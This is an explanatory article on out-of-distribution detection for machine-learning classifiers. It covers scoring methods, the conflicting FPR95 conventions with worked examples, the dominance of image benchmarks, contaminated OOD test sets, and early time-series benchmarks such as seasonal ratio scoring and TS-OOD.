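# Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks for time series, video and text

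## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. Suppose a fitness watch uses a classifier trained on accelerometer recordings of walking, running and cycling. If the owner goes rowing, the classifier still outputs one of its three labels, and the watch might log half an hour of cycling. An OOD detector is an extra check, usually attached to the classifier, that should flag the rowing so that the watch can withhold the label or ask the owner what the activity was.

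Classifiers are often confident in their predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Part of the cause is the softmax function, which turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities that sum to one. It uses exponentials, so a small difference in raw output becomes a large difference in probability.

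### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are the kind of data the developers trained the model to handle, as the benchmark defines it. Everything else is OOD, and the detector should flag it. Nearly every detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for the input $x$ and flags the input if $S(x) \geq \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold. Here, a higher score means a more unusual input. Some papers reverse the sign and flag inputs with low scores instead.

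What counts as OOD depends on how the benchmark defines it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image classifiers, they proposed one, under which a distribution is OOD if some region holds practically all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Read literally, this makes blurred photographs of dogs OOD for a model trained on sharp ones, but the paper counts them as ID because their class is known. The formula doesn't determine which changes a detector should flag, so people have to decide that for each application. Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) make the same point about network data in *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*: a graph of a known class from a new domain is ID if the goal is to detect new classes, but OOD if the goal is to detect anything from outside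 the original domain.

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift changes what the input is about, for instance when a class absent from training appears. A background shift, which many papers call covariate shift, changes the style, source, sensor or setting while the classes stay the same. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) define the two formally by dividing an input's features into two independent parts, semantic features $\phi_s$, which vary with the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which do not, so that $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. For a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Switching to book reviews is mainly a background shift, because the words of praise stay much the same while "movie" becomes "book". Real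 shifts often mix the two kinds, and Arora and colleagues then classify them by the more prominent one.

A second distinction concerns distance. Near-OOD data resemble the ID data closely, far-OOD data hardly at all.

| | Sensors: a watch that knows walking, running and cycling | Video: a classifier of tennis, football and diving clips | Text: an assistant that books flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic shift | Rowing | Fencing | A request for meal vouchers |
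| Background shift | Running, recorded by another brand of watch | Tennis, filmed at night from a drone | A flight booking in heavy slang |
| Near-OOD | Climbing stairs | Badminton | A request to book a train |
| Far-OOD | The watch lying on a washing machine | Traffic-camera footage | A page of a tenancy agreement |

Papers define near-OOD and far-OOD data differently. In the first *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD sets also have an obvious change of style. Zhang and colleagues sort some of their sets by content and others by how badly existing detectors do on them. When sets are sorted by detector performance, a finding that near-OOD data are harder is true by construction.

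### Open-set recognition and anomaly detection

Open-set recognition is an older task that overlaps with OOD detection enough to cause confusion. It requires a system to reject inputs from unseen classes and still classify the known classes correctly. The two tasks differ mostly in how they are tested. According to *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), OOD researchers take unfamiliar images from other datasets, while open-set researchers take them from other categories. A different dataset usually brings new backgrounds as well as new classes, so an OOD test of this kind can't show which of the two the detector picked up. Wang and colleagues ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test and found that methods that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The boundary between the tasks isn't firm, since *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution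 Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) includes classifying the known classes in its definition of OOD detection.

Anomaly detection looks for unusual events, such as a bearing starting to grind or a person climbing over a fence, often without any classifier. Cai and colleagues note that anomaly detection and OOD detection have the same target when "normal" defines ID and the anomalies define OOD. The tasks differ when data from a new source are normal for the application, as with a healthy bearing on a new machine, because the data are then OOD but not anomalous. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put both tasks in one framework with novelty detection and outlier detection, partly because the fine differences between them kept confusing readers.

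### Four scores

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel introduced. If $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's raw output for class $k$, then

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \, p(y=k \mid x), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

An input gets a high out-of-distribution score when the classifier has low confidence in its top class. The method needs only a trained classifier, which requires class labels. It also does better in the noise experiment than the classifier's 91% confidence on noise would suggest, because most real digits got higher confidence and a detector needs only that difference.

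The Mahalanobis distance works on features, meaning the list of numbers $z$ that an inner layer of the network computes for $x$. Let $\mu_k$ be the average feature vector of training class $k$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary in each direction around their class averages. The score is the squared distance to the closest class:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \min_k \, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k).$$

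The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to differences along directions in which the training data vary a lot. This form requires features and class labels, but a version that uses a single average for all the training data requires only features.

Both versions assume that the training features form roughly elliptical clouds. The nearest-neighbour distance drops that assumption and measures how far $z$ lies from the $m$-th closest feature vector in the training set, $z_{(m)}$:

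$$S_{\text{NN}}(x) = \lVert z - z_{(m)} \rVert.$$

Nearest-neighbor distance needs no labels, but it requires storing the training features and searching them for every new input. Lang and colleagues credit the use of Mahalanobis distance in deep networks to Lee and colleagues (2018) and the use of nearest-neighbor distance to Sun and colleagues (2022).

Perplexity belongs to text. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens,

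$$S_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Computing the score requires a language model, usually one tuned on the ID texts, but no class labels. Arora and colleagues write the formula without the minus sign, so in their paper a high value means a familiar text.

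Confidence and density scores respond to different kinds of shift. Arora and colleagues show that background features, being independent of the label, cancel out of the ideal classifier's probabilities, leaving $p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\,p(y)$, where $\phi_s$ are the semantic features. A perfect classifier's confidence therefore carries no information about a background shift. The probability of the whole input, $p(x)$, which perplexity approximates, depends on both background and semantic features. They tested this on artificial data with 200 features in two clusters, where the ideal classifier and the true density are known exactly. As they moved the background features further away, detection by density improved and detection by confidence did not. Confidence did better under large semantic shifts, because the density score is also affected by irrelevant variation in the background.

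Feature distances have a weakness too, because they can't detect changes that the features don't capture. Cai and colleagues fitted Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance, a method closely related to the Mahalanobis score, to the raw features of nodes in synthetic graphs. On unseen classes, it did better than all eight detectors they compared. When they rewired the links but kept every node's features the same, it performed close to chance.

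### AUROC and FPR95 on forty scores

Suppose a detector has scored 20 ID and 20 OOD inputs, and the scores happen to be the whole numbers from 1 to 40:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 ID | 1–8, 10–14, 16–20, 22, 30 |
| 20 OOD | 9, 15, 21, 23–29, 31–40 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with half credit for ties, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With 20 OOD and 20 ID inputs, there are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The OOD input with score 9 outscores eight ID inputs, the one with score 15 outscores 13, and the one with score 21 outscores 18. The seven with scores from 23 to 29 each outscore 19 ID inputs, and the top ten each outscore all 20. That makes 8 +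 13 + 18 + 133 + 200 = 372 pairs in the right order, and an AUROC of 372/400 = 0.93.

AUROC requires no threshold, which is convenient for researchers. A company that builds a detector into a watch must pick a threshold, and AUROC doesn't help it do so. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, describes the detector at a single threshold. "Positive" can mean either ID or OOD, so FPR95 can refer to two different measurements.

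One conventional metric, FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. In the example, the detector must accept 19 of the 20 ID inputs, so it flags every score above 22. It accepts the OOD inputs with scores 9, 15 and 21, so FPR95 is 3/20, or 15%.

The other convention fixes the share of OOD inputs caught at 95% and reports the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged. To catch 19 of the 20 OOD inputs, the detector has to flag every input that scores 15 or higher. This also flags seven of the 20 ID inputs (those scoring 16 to 20, 22 and 30), so FPR95 is 35%.

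So the same detector, on the same data, has an FPR95 of 15% or 35%, depending on the convention. Consider a second detector that mirrors the first, with every score subtracted from 41 and the two groups swapped. Its AUROC is also 0.93, but its FPR95 is 35% under the first convention and 15% under the second. The two conventions therefore rank the detectors in opposite order, and a carelessly compiled table with one figure from each paper could show them as equal.

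The published literature has this problem. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) fixes the ID side, while *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) fixes the OOD side. Papers still differed in May 2026, when *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) followed the first convention and *What Information Matters?* (2026) followed the second. Work on text is also split. Lang and colleagues fix the ID side, whereas Arora and colleagues and *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) fix the OOD side and call the result FAR95, for false alarm rate.

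Knowing which group a paper calls positive is not always enough to tell how it calculated FPR95. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark of medical images, calls OOD the positive class but measures FPR95 with 95% of the ID data correctly classified. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) found papers that cite one another and switch between the two methods "without explicit clarification". Becktor and colleagues label the variants FPR95<sub>ID</sub> and FPR95<sub>OOD</sub>, after the group each one treats as positive. Until such labels become normal, readers can safely compare figures only within one paper or between papers that state the same convention.

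Fixing the ID side seems better for most purposes, because developers have ID data and can set the threshold before deployment. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024) point out in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* that OOD samples are often unavailable up front. The OOD-side convention sets the threshold on the OOD data being tested, so the threshold can change with every new OOD dataset. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) object to such changing thresholds in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, because a system in use has to work with a single threshold.

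*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, points out that under either convention, a detector that does no better than chance has an FPR95 of about 95%, not 50%. One detector in Cai and colleagues' comparison reached an AUROC of 0.61 on unseen classes, but with the threshold set to keep 95% of ID inputs, it let through 91.6% of the OOD inputs, close to the chance level. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs. In one of Liang and colleagues' image tests, MSP had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 34.7% of the OOD images.

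### When OOD inputs are rare

Neither measure depends on prevalence, the share of inputs that are truly OOD, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose that 1% of inputs are OOD, and that a detector catches 95% of them with false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. Its FPR95 is 5% under both conventions, which is excellent by the standards of most benchmarks. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags 95 of the 100 that are OOD, but also 495 of the 9,900 that are ID. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are correct.

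In general, with prevalence $\pi$, catch rate $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are right (the precision) is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are right, depends on how common out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are. The same detector can have a precision of 95% when half the inputs are OOD and 2% when one in a thousand is. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich test with one OOD input for every five in-distribution inputs, and at that ratio the detector's precision would be 79%.

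Some papers therefore add the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over thresholds and so changes with prevalence. An AUPR is almost impossible to interpret without the prevalence, as Hendrycks and Gimpel's results show. Their detector had an AUROC of 0.95 in two tests, one using photographs of scenes as OOD inputs to a classifier of objects and animals, and the other using news stories about unseen topics. With OOD as the positive class, the AUPR was 97% for the photographs, where OOD inputs made up 67% of the test set, and 60% for the news stories, where they made up 7%.

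FPR95 also has a limitation when OOD inputs are rare. The ID-side convention fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. At 1% prevalence, fewer than 17% of alarms would then be correct, even if the detector caught every OOD input. For half of its alarms to be correct while it catches 95% of OOD inputs, a detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1%, and FPR95 under this convention does not measure performance at that rate. For a watch that scores a new stretch of movement every ten seconds, a 5% rate means about 430 false alarms a day if each flagged stretch counts as a separate alarm.

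## Why most detection research uses image classifiers

From the start, out-of-distribution detection research covered text and speech as well as images. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on all three when they introduced it in 2016, in a paper that *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits with coining the field's name. Of the 25 pairings of ID and OOD data in their main experiments, 16 involve text or speech.

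The image tests used classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The OOD inputs included scenes, letters and random noise, and AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.99. Results on text varied more. With a classifier of film reviews, MSP detected product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95, but with a classifier of newsgroup posts it reached only 0.75 on unseen subjects. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, it scored 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blogs. For speech, the tests used a recogniser of English speech sounds, and AUROC was 0.98 or higher on recordings with added background noise and 0.85 on Chinese speech. The paper suggested testing new detectors on film reviews and tweets as well as on digits and photographs, because "vision-only demonstrations may not transfer well".

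The best-known later work mostly focused on images. Liang and colleagues' 2017 paper has "image" in its title, and its method, ODIN, includes a step that slightly changes every pixel, which has no direct equivalent for words. Researchers then kept training on one image collection and testing with others, but moved from CIFAR to ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

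### A standard image benchmark

By 2022 the recipe had many incompatible versions. The first *OpenOOD* was a response to authors who reported only the datasets on which their method did well, to benchmarks where scores already exceeded 99%, and to differences in how papers prepared the same images. Zhang and colleagues later charted the test data of more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. Their version 1.5 fixes the data as follows:

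| ID set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD data for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 (scenes) | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | The same four | The same 20 classes |
| ImageNet-1K, or 200 of its classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist (plants), Textures, OpenImage-O | Held-out part of OpenImage-O |

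Many scores have settings to adjust, so the choice of tuning data matters. Several earlier authors, including Liang and colleagues, adjusted theirs on the OOD images used for the final test, which makes results look better than they are. Zhang and colleagues hold back separate ID and OOD images for tuning, and the OOD tuning classes don't appear in the OOD test. They also keep the test classes out of the OOD images that some methods train on. The first version allowed that overlap, so a method could see examples of the "unknown" classes before the test.

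Researchers also share code, so a few lines are enough to load a pretrained classifier, download the test images and run any of about 40 methods. Results go on a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which has six rankings, all for image classification. Two of these are "full-spectrum" rankings, which add background-shifted images of known classes to the in-distribution test images, so a detector scores lower if it flags a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. On ImageNet-1K, this lowers MSP's near-OOD AUROC from 0.76 to 0.61.

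### Why images were easier

Nobody has tested why image classifiers came to dominate detection research. Researchers gave some of the reasons when explaining their own choices, and the rest are inferences.

The best-documented reason is that image researchers could reuse existing datasets as test data. Earlier anomaly-detection work with deep classifiers often had low-quality or proprietary datasets, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided this problem by reusing existing datasets. Almost any collection of photographs can serve as OOD data for another if their classes don't overlap. Sensor recordings are harder to reuse. A 12-channel electrocardiogram doesn't fit a network built for a watch's three-axis accelerometer, and if researchers convert it to fit, the detector may only detect the change of sensor.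 Video datasets also differ in frame rate and camera style. Text is about as easy to reuse as images, although text datasets can also differ in ways unrelated to their content. In one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's pairs, the ID film reviews were full-length and the OOD ones were snippets.

Researchers can borrow photographs from other datasets partly because they can resize them all to the same shape. It seems safe to infer that this helped images to dominate detection research, although Hendrycks and Gimpel mention only in passing that they resized images "when necessary". A shrunken photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but stretching a recording of walking to fill a longer window slows the steps down and may make it look like a different activity. Cutting a video to a fixed number of frames can remove the end of an action, and cutting a text can remove the sentence that made it unusual. Resizing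 has caused problems for images too. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular sets of resized images because obvious artifacts made detection trivial.

Class labels are another advantage of images, because MSP and many of its successors depend on them. The first *OpenOOD* includes photographs of factory products with no classes, and its OOD detection methods can't run on them. Much sensor data also lacks classes, such as hours of recordings from a machine running normally. Video collections often have action labels, but one label may cover a long clip in which the action takes up a few seconds. Models that generate text have no classifier head, the layer that would assign an input to one of a fixed list of classes. Still, a shortage of labels can't fully explain the focus on images, since Hendrycks and Gimpel found labelled text to use in 2016.

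Shared pretrained networks are probably a bigger reason why researchers used images rather than text. Anyone can download an ImageNet classifier, and Zhang and colleagues left the ImageNet training set unmodified so that existing models would work with their benchmark. Hendrycks and Gimpel had no shared model for text, so they used averaged word vectors for film reviews, a one-layer network for news stories and a recurrent network for tagging parts of speech in newspaper text. Large pretrained text models began to spread only in about 2018, when the image tests were already established. Sensor data vary so much in channels and sampling rate that no single network has become standard, as ResNet-50 has in the ImageNet tests. Pretrained video networks exist, but each input contains many frames, so every experiment takes more computation.

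Leaderboards probably reinforce the pattern. Researchers with a new image score can compare it with dozens of others in an afternoon, while those with a score for vibration sensors may first have to assemble the data, the classifiers and the competing scores. This incentive is an inference, but papers have documented its likely effect. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most detectors on CIFAR and ImageNet, so its experiments retune them for each benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found that the two strongest scores on ResNet-50 did much worse on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They suspect that researchers had tailored most such scores to networks like ResNet.

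### Benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Recent research still concentrates on images. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) lists CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the popular in-distribution datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists far more image datasets than text datasets. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling* uses three benchmarks, for everyday photographs, medical images and industrial images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) draws another OOD test from the ImageNet validation photographs.

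Zhang and colleagues planned a version 2 of *OpenOOD* that would go beyond image classification, including to language. As of June 2026, the latest release was still version 1.5, from June 2023. *OpenHAIV* (2025) describes an extension to detectors based on vision-language models, which process images and text together, but the inputs these detectors flag are images. Exceptions include *OOD-RL-Bench*, which uses recordings of a simulated lunar lander. Research on images is clearly more common, but none of these works counts papers by type of data, so the size of the gap is unknown.

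*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer kind of model, the vision-language model, but only on still images. Lin, Bai and colleagues argue that defining OOD by unseen classes makes little sense for these models, because their training data are enormous, often secret and not organised into a fixed list of classes. They instead call an object OOD if it has little to do with the main content of the picture or appears in an unusual form. They had several models score how well an image matches the name of an object in it. Objects that all the models treated as atypical became hard items, objects on which the models disagreed became simple ones, and people checked the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items and measures whether a model answers correctly. A model gets no credit for flagging an image as unfamiliar, so OODBench doesn't test OOD detection as defined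 here.

### Known classes in the OOD sets

Years of research on images have also exposed faults in the tests, the most serious of which concerned the OOD sets. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the sets commonly used with ImageNet-1K and counted those that showed an object from one of the 1,000 known classes.

| "OOD" set | Images showing a known class | Use in OpenOOD v1.5 with ImageNet-1K |
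|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | None |
| Species | 57.0% | None |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | None |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | None |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Far-OOD |

Some of this contamination is categorical, meaning that an entire OOD class belongs to a known one. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has "hay". The rest is incidental, meaning that an individual image happens to show a known class, such as a zebra in a picture filed under "striped".

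Contaminated test sets can penalise better classifiers. One image labelled as a flying fox also had oranges, a known class, in the background. A strong classifier confidently recognised the oranges, which counted as a missed OOD input, while a weaker one guessed squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a successful detection. Contamination also hides differences between detectors. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images from Species, the false positive rate improved by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis score but by only 25.6% for MSP.

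The rates in the table also limit how high a perfect detector can score. Such a detector would score every truly OOD image in SSB-hard above all ID images and treat the 41.6% with known objects like any other ID images. In pairwise comparisons with ID images, it would rank the first group higher every time and the second group higher half the time, so its AUROC would be 0.584 + 0.416/2, or about 0.79. Averaged with a perfect result on the clean NINCO set, this gives a near-OOD score of about 0.90. The best score Zhang and colleagues report is 0.82, about 0.08 below that ceiling.

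Published results on Places have gone below the equivalent limit. A perfect detector that accepted 95% of the images with known objects would have an FPR95 of about 57%. Lu and colleagues compare ten methods on ImageNet-1K and Places, and the lowest FPR95 is 27.6%. If their Places images are the usual subset and the threshold keeps 95% of ID images, the method with that score must flag more than half of the images that contain a known object. Part of the apparent progress on Places would then come from failing to recognize objects the classifier is supposed to know.

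Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that an OOD set cannot be both clean and difficult unless someone checks the images by hand. Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They looked at every image themselves, using a classifier's five best guesses to help them remember the 1,000 known classes, and left out anything ambiguous.

*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) addresses a different fault. NINCO takes its images from several sources, so a detector might respond to a change of source. To keep the collection process the same, Yang and colleagues drew 31,807 images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes. They removed every class above or below a known class in the hierarchy of labels, and then classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as violin and viola. They also removed all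 living things, because the hierarchy handles them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't place cattle under herbivores. Removing living things makes the set cleaner, but the set can't test whether a detector notices an unfamiliar animal, whereas more than half of NINCO's classes are species.

Yang and colleagues used this set to compare the effects of new classes and new styles. They selected images of each kind that a separate network measured as about equally distant from ImageNet-1K, and found that modern detectors responded more strongly to the change of style. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but moved two detectors' scores substantially towards OOD. On new classes, the eight other methods they tested were little better than MSP. Later work, including *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), uses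 both cleaned sets.

Such repairs would be harder for some other types of data. A person can spot a zebra in a photograph immediately, but few people could find ten seconds of running in an accelerometer trace.

### The case for working on images first

One reasonable defence of using image classifiers is that most scores need only a classifier's raw outputs or inner features, which classifiers of sensor recordings or text also have. Researchers could develop scores on images, where data are easy to get, and apply them to other kinds of data later. The first *OpenOOD* paper calls such scores plug-and-play, and Zhang and colleagues argue that their framework needs only minimal changes to work with any model whose output resembles a classifier's.

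Zhang and colleagues' own trial of this is weak. They took a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face and used textures and scenes as OOD inputs, which should be easy to tell from faces. MSP had an AUROC of 0.58 on textures and 0.40 on scenes, where chance is 0.5. An energy score, which combines all the raw outputs into one number, had 0.45 and 0.64. Zhang and colleagues count this as strong evidence of applicability because at least one method was about ten points or more above chance on each set. But the method that worked on each set could be chosen only after seeing the results, and it did worse than chance on the other set. The trial shows that the code runs on a new task, but that task also used images.

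Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments are more informative. MSP carried over from images to speech, but how well it worked depended on the network. It worked on their first recogniser only after they excluded the "blank" output, which the recogniser predicts with high confidence at most moments. It then detected added airport noise with an AUROC of 0.99. On a second network of a different design, its AUROC for the same kind of noise was only 0.75, because the noise hardly affected that network's accuracy. A detector they trained on artificially noisy speech reached 1.00.

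Method rankings don't carry over reliably even between image sets. In Zhang and colleagues' near-OOD tests with standard training, nearest-neighbour distance ranks first on CIFAR-10, at 0.91, but falls behind MSP on ImageNet-1K, at 0.71 against 0.76. ASH, which discards most of a late layer's activity before computing a score, ranks first on ImageNet-1K but well behind MSP on CIFAR-10.

The defence can be tested by running a fixed set of scores, with the same code, on classifiers of sensor data, video and text, and checking whether the ranking on images predicts the ranking elsewhere. Researchers have begun to try image methods on sensor data, and the methods have transferred poorly.

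## Time-series benchmarks and their two ways of choosing unfamiliar data

Most tests of OOD detection on time series take their data from two archives built to compare classifiers. The University of California, Riverside (UCR) archive began in 2002 with 16 datasets and had 128 by 2021, according to *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021). Its datasets are univariate, meaning each series is a single list of numbers, such as a freezer's power use over time. The University of East Anglia (UEA) archive has 30 multivariate datasets, whose series have several channels, such as the three axes of an accelerometer.

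The datasets are small by the standards of image research. *MONSTER* (Dempster, Foumani and colleagues, 2025) gives median sizes of 217 examples for UCR and 255 for UEA, whereas ImageNet-1K has 1.2 million training photographs. MONSTER itself is a newer collection with larger datasets, and *The Multiverse of Time Series Machine Learning* (2026) is another new collection, but the main OOD benchmarks still use UCR and UEA.

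Neither archive marks any series as OOD, so researchers have to choose the unfamiliar data themselves. Some hold out some of a dataset's classes during training and use those as OOD data, while others use series from a different dataset.

### Seasonal ratio scoring

An early detector made for time series came with tests that used different datasets. Belkhouja, Yan and Doppa (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Time-Series Domain*, knew of no earlier work on the problem. Their method, seasonal ratio scoring, assumes that each class has one characteristic pattern, such as the rhythm of a running stride, and that every series in the class is that pattern plus noise. It works as follows:

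1. Join all training series of class $y$ end to end and apply STL, a standard procedure that separates a signal into a repeating pattern, a slow trend and a remainder. The repeating part, together with the average trend, becomes the class pattern $S_y$.
2. Subtract the pattern from each training series $x$ to get its remainder, $r = x - S_y$.
3. Train two generative models, one to estimate the likelihood of whole series given their class and one to do the same for remainders.
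4. For a new input, let the classifier predict a class $\hat{y}$ and compute

$$\mathrm{SR}(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \hat{y})}{p(x - S_{\hat{y}} \mid \hat{y})}.$$

5. Flag the input if this ratio is too far above or below its average on the training data.

People start a movement at different times and perform it at different speeds, so an optional step stretches, shortens or shifts each series to line it up with the class pattern. A single pattern can also fail to fit a whole class. Belkhouja and colleagues give the example of running, which athletes and young people do differently, and suggest dividing such a class into groups.

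The theory behind the score has a gap. Belkhouja and colleagues argue that the ratio is 1 for ID inputs and differs from 1 for OOD inputs. But $S_y$ is a constant for each class, and subtracting a constant from a random quantity only shifts its distribution. The density of $x$ therefore equals the density of the remainder at $x - S_y$ for every $x$, whether ID or OOD. With two perfect density models, the ratio would always be 1 and the method would detect nothing. Any success must come from the two networks making different errors on data unlike their training data, which the derivation doesn't address.

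The score still did well in experiments by Belkhouja and colleagues, who used six multivariate datasets as ID and others as OOD. Some OOD datasets came from the same field of application as the ID data ("in-domain") and some from other fields ("cross-domain"). With the alignment step, seasonal ratio scoring had the highest AUROC in 70% of the in-domain comparisons and 73% of the cross-domain ones. On a set of brain recordings, alignment raised the in-domain AUROC from 0.75 to 0.90. The method did worst on a set of heart recordings with only 12 training series. Its AUROC was 0.61 in two of the cross-domain tests on that set, and in one of those an older method, likelihood regret, scored 0.99.

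The high scores are hard to interpret because of how Belkhouja and colleagues prepared the data. A series from another dataset rarely has the right length or number of channels, so they cut off any excess and filled in whatever was missing with zeros. One of their tests used Cricket, a dataset of arm signals, as ID and Libras, a dataset of sign-language movements, as OOD. A Cricket series has 7,182 numbers (six channels of 1,197 steps) and a Libras series has 90 (two channels of 45 steps), so a padded Libras series is almost 99% zeros. Seasonal ratio scoring reached an AUROC of 0.99 on this pair without alignment, but a program that counted zeros should do at least as well. This padding is a source artifact, a difference in format that reveals which dataset an input came from.

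The brain-recording detector's results without alignment also look suspicious, because its AUROC was exactly 0.75 on eight of its nine OOD datasets, which included heart signals and arm movements. If the score depended on the content of such different signals, the figures would probably vary.

### Hiding half the classes

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025) object to this way of testing in *TS-OOD*, arguing that recordings of brains, hearts and industrial machines differ so much that they are relatively easy to tell apart. They make the same objection to the tests of CODiT, a detector for cyber-physical systems. Their benchmark takes ID and OOD data from the same dataset, so the sensors, channels and series length match.

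The benchmark uses 13 UEA datasets. In each, the first half of the classes is ID and the second half is OOD, and the detector never sees the second half before the test. The test data are an even mix of unseen series from both halves. No large pretrained network was available for such varied signals, so every classifier was trained from scratch on the ID classes. The experiments compare three designs: a ResNet with one-dimensional filters that slide along the series, a transformer, and an LSTM, which is a recurrent network that reads one time step at a time.

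Most of the detectors were designed for images and need only a trained classifier. They included MSP, ODIN, the energy score, the Mahalanobis distance, and two methods, ReAct and DICE, that limit or remove part of the network's activity before scoring. Gungor and colleagues also tested deep feature modelling, which assumes that the features of a known class occupy only a few directions in feature space. For each class, the method finds those directions with principal component analysis, projects a new input's features onto them, and tries to reconstruct the original features from the projection. The OOD score is the reconstruction error.

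Most of the image methods did poorly, and ReAct and DICE were among the weakest. Deep feature modelling did better than the others on all three network designs. The ResNet gave the best results on average, and the LSTM gave clearly the worst.

Gungor and colleagues also tried contrastive training, in which a network learns to give similar features to altered copies of a series. The best of seven alterations was magnitude warping, which multiplies a series by a smooth random curve. Its average AUROC was 0.634 across all the detectors, including weak ones, on a selection of the datasets, so the figure describes the typical image method and not the best available detector. The choice of alteration also mattered a great deal within single datasets such as Libras, where the average was 0.76 with magnitude warping and 0.61 with added noise. Cutting the series into pieces and shuffling them came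 second overall, with 0.619. This alteration teaches the network to ignore the order of the pieces, even though order should matter for detecting unusual sequences. Its good result suggests that many of these class splits can be solved without much attention to order.

The datasets are a serious limitation. Ten of the 13 have fewer than 300 training series, even before half the classes are removed. Handwriting has 150 training series for 26 classes, so the classifier is trained on 13 classes with about six examples each. HandMovementDirection has four classes, so the classifier is trained on only two. It also has only 74 test series, so small differences between detectors mean little. On average, the ResNet correctly classified about 74% of the test series from known classes.

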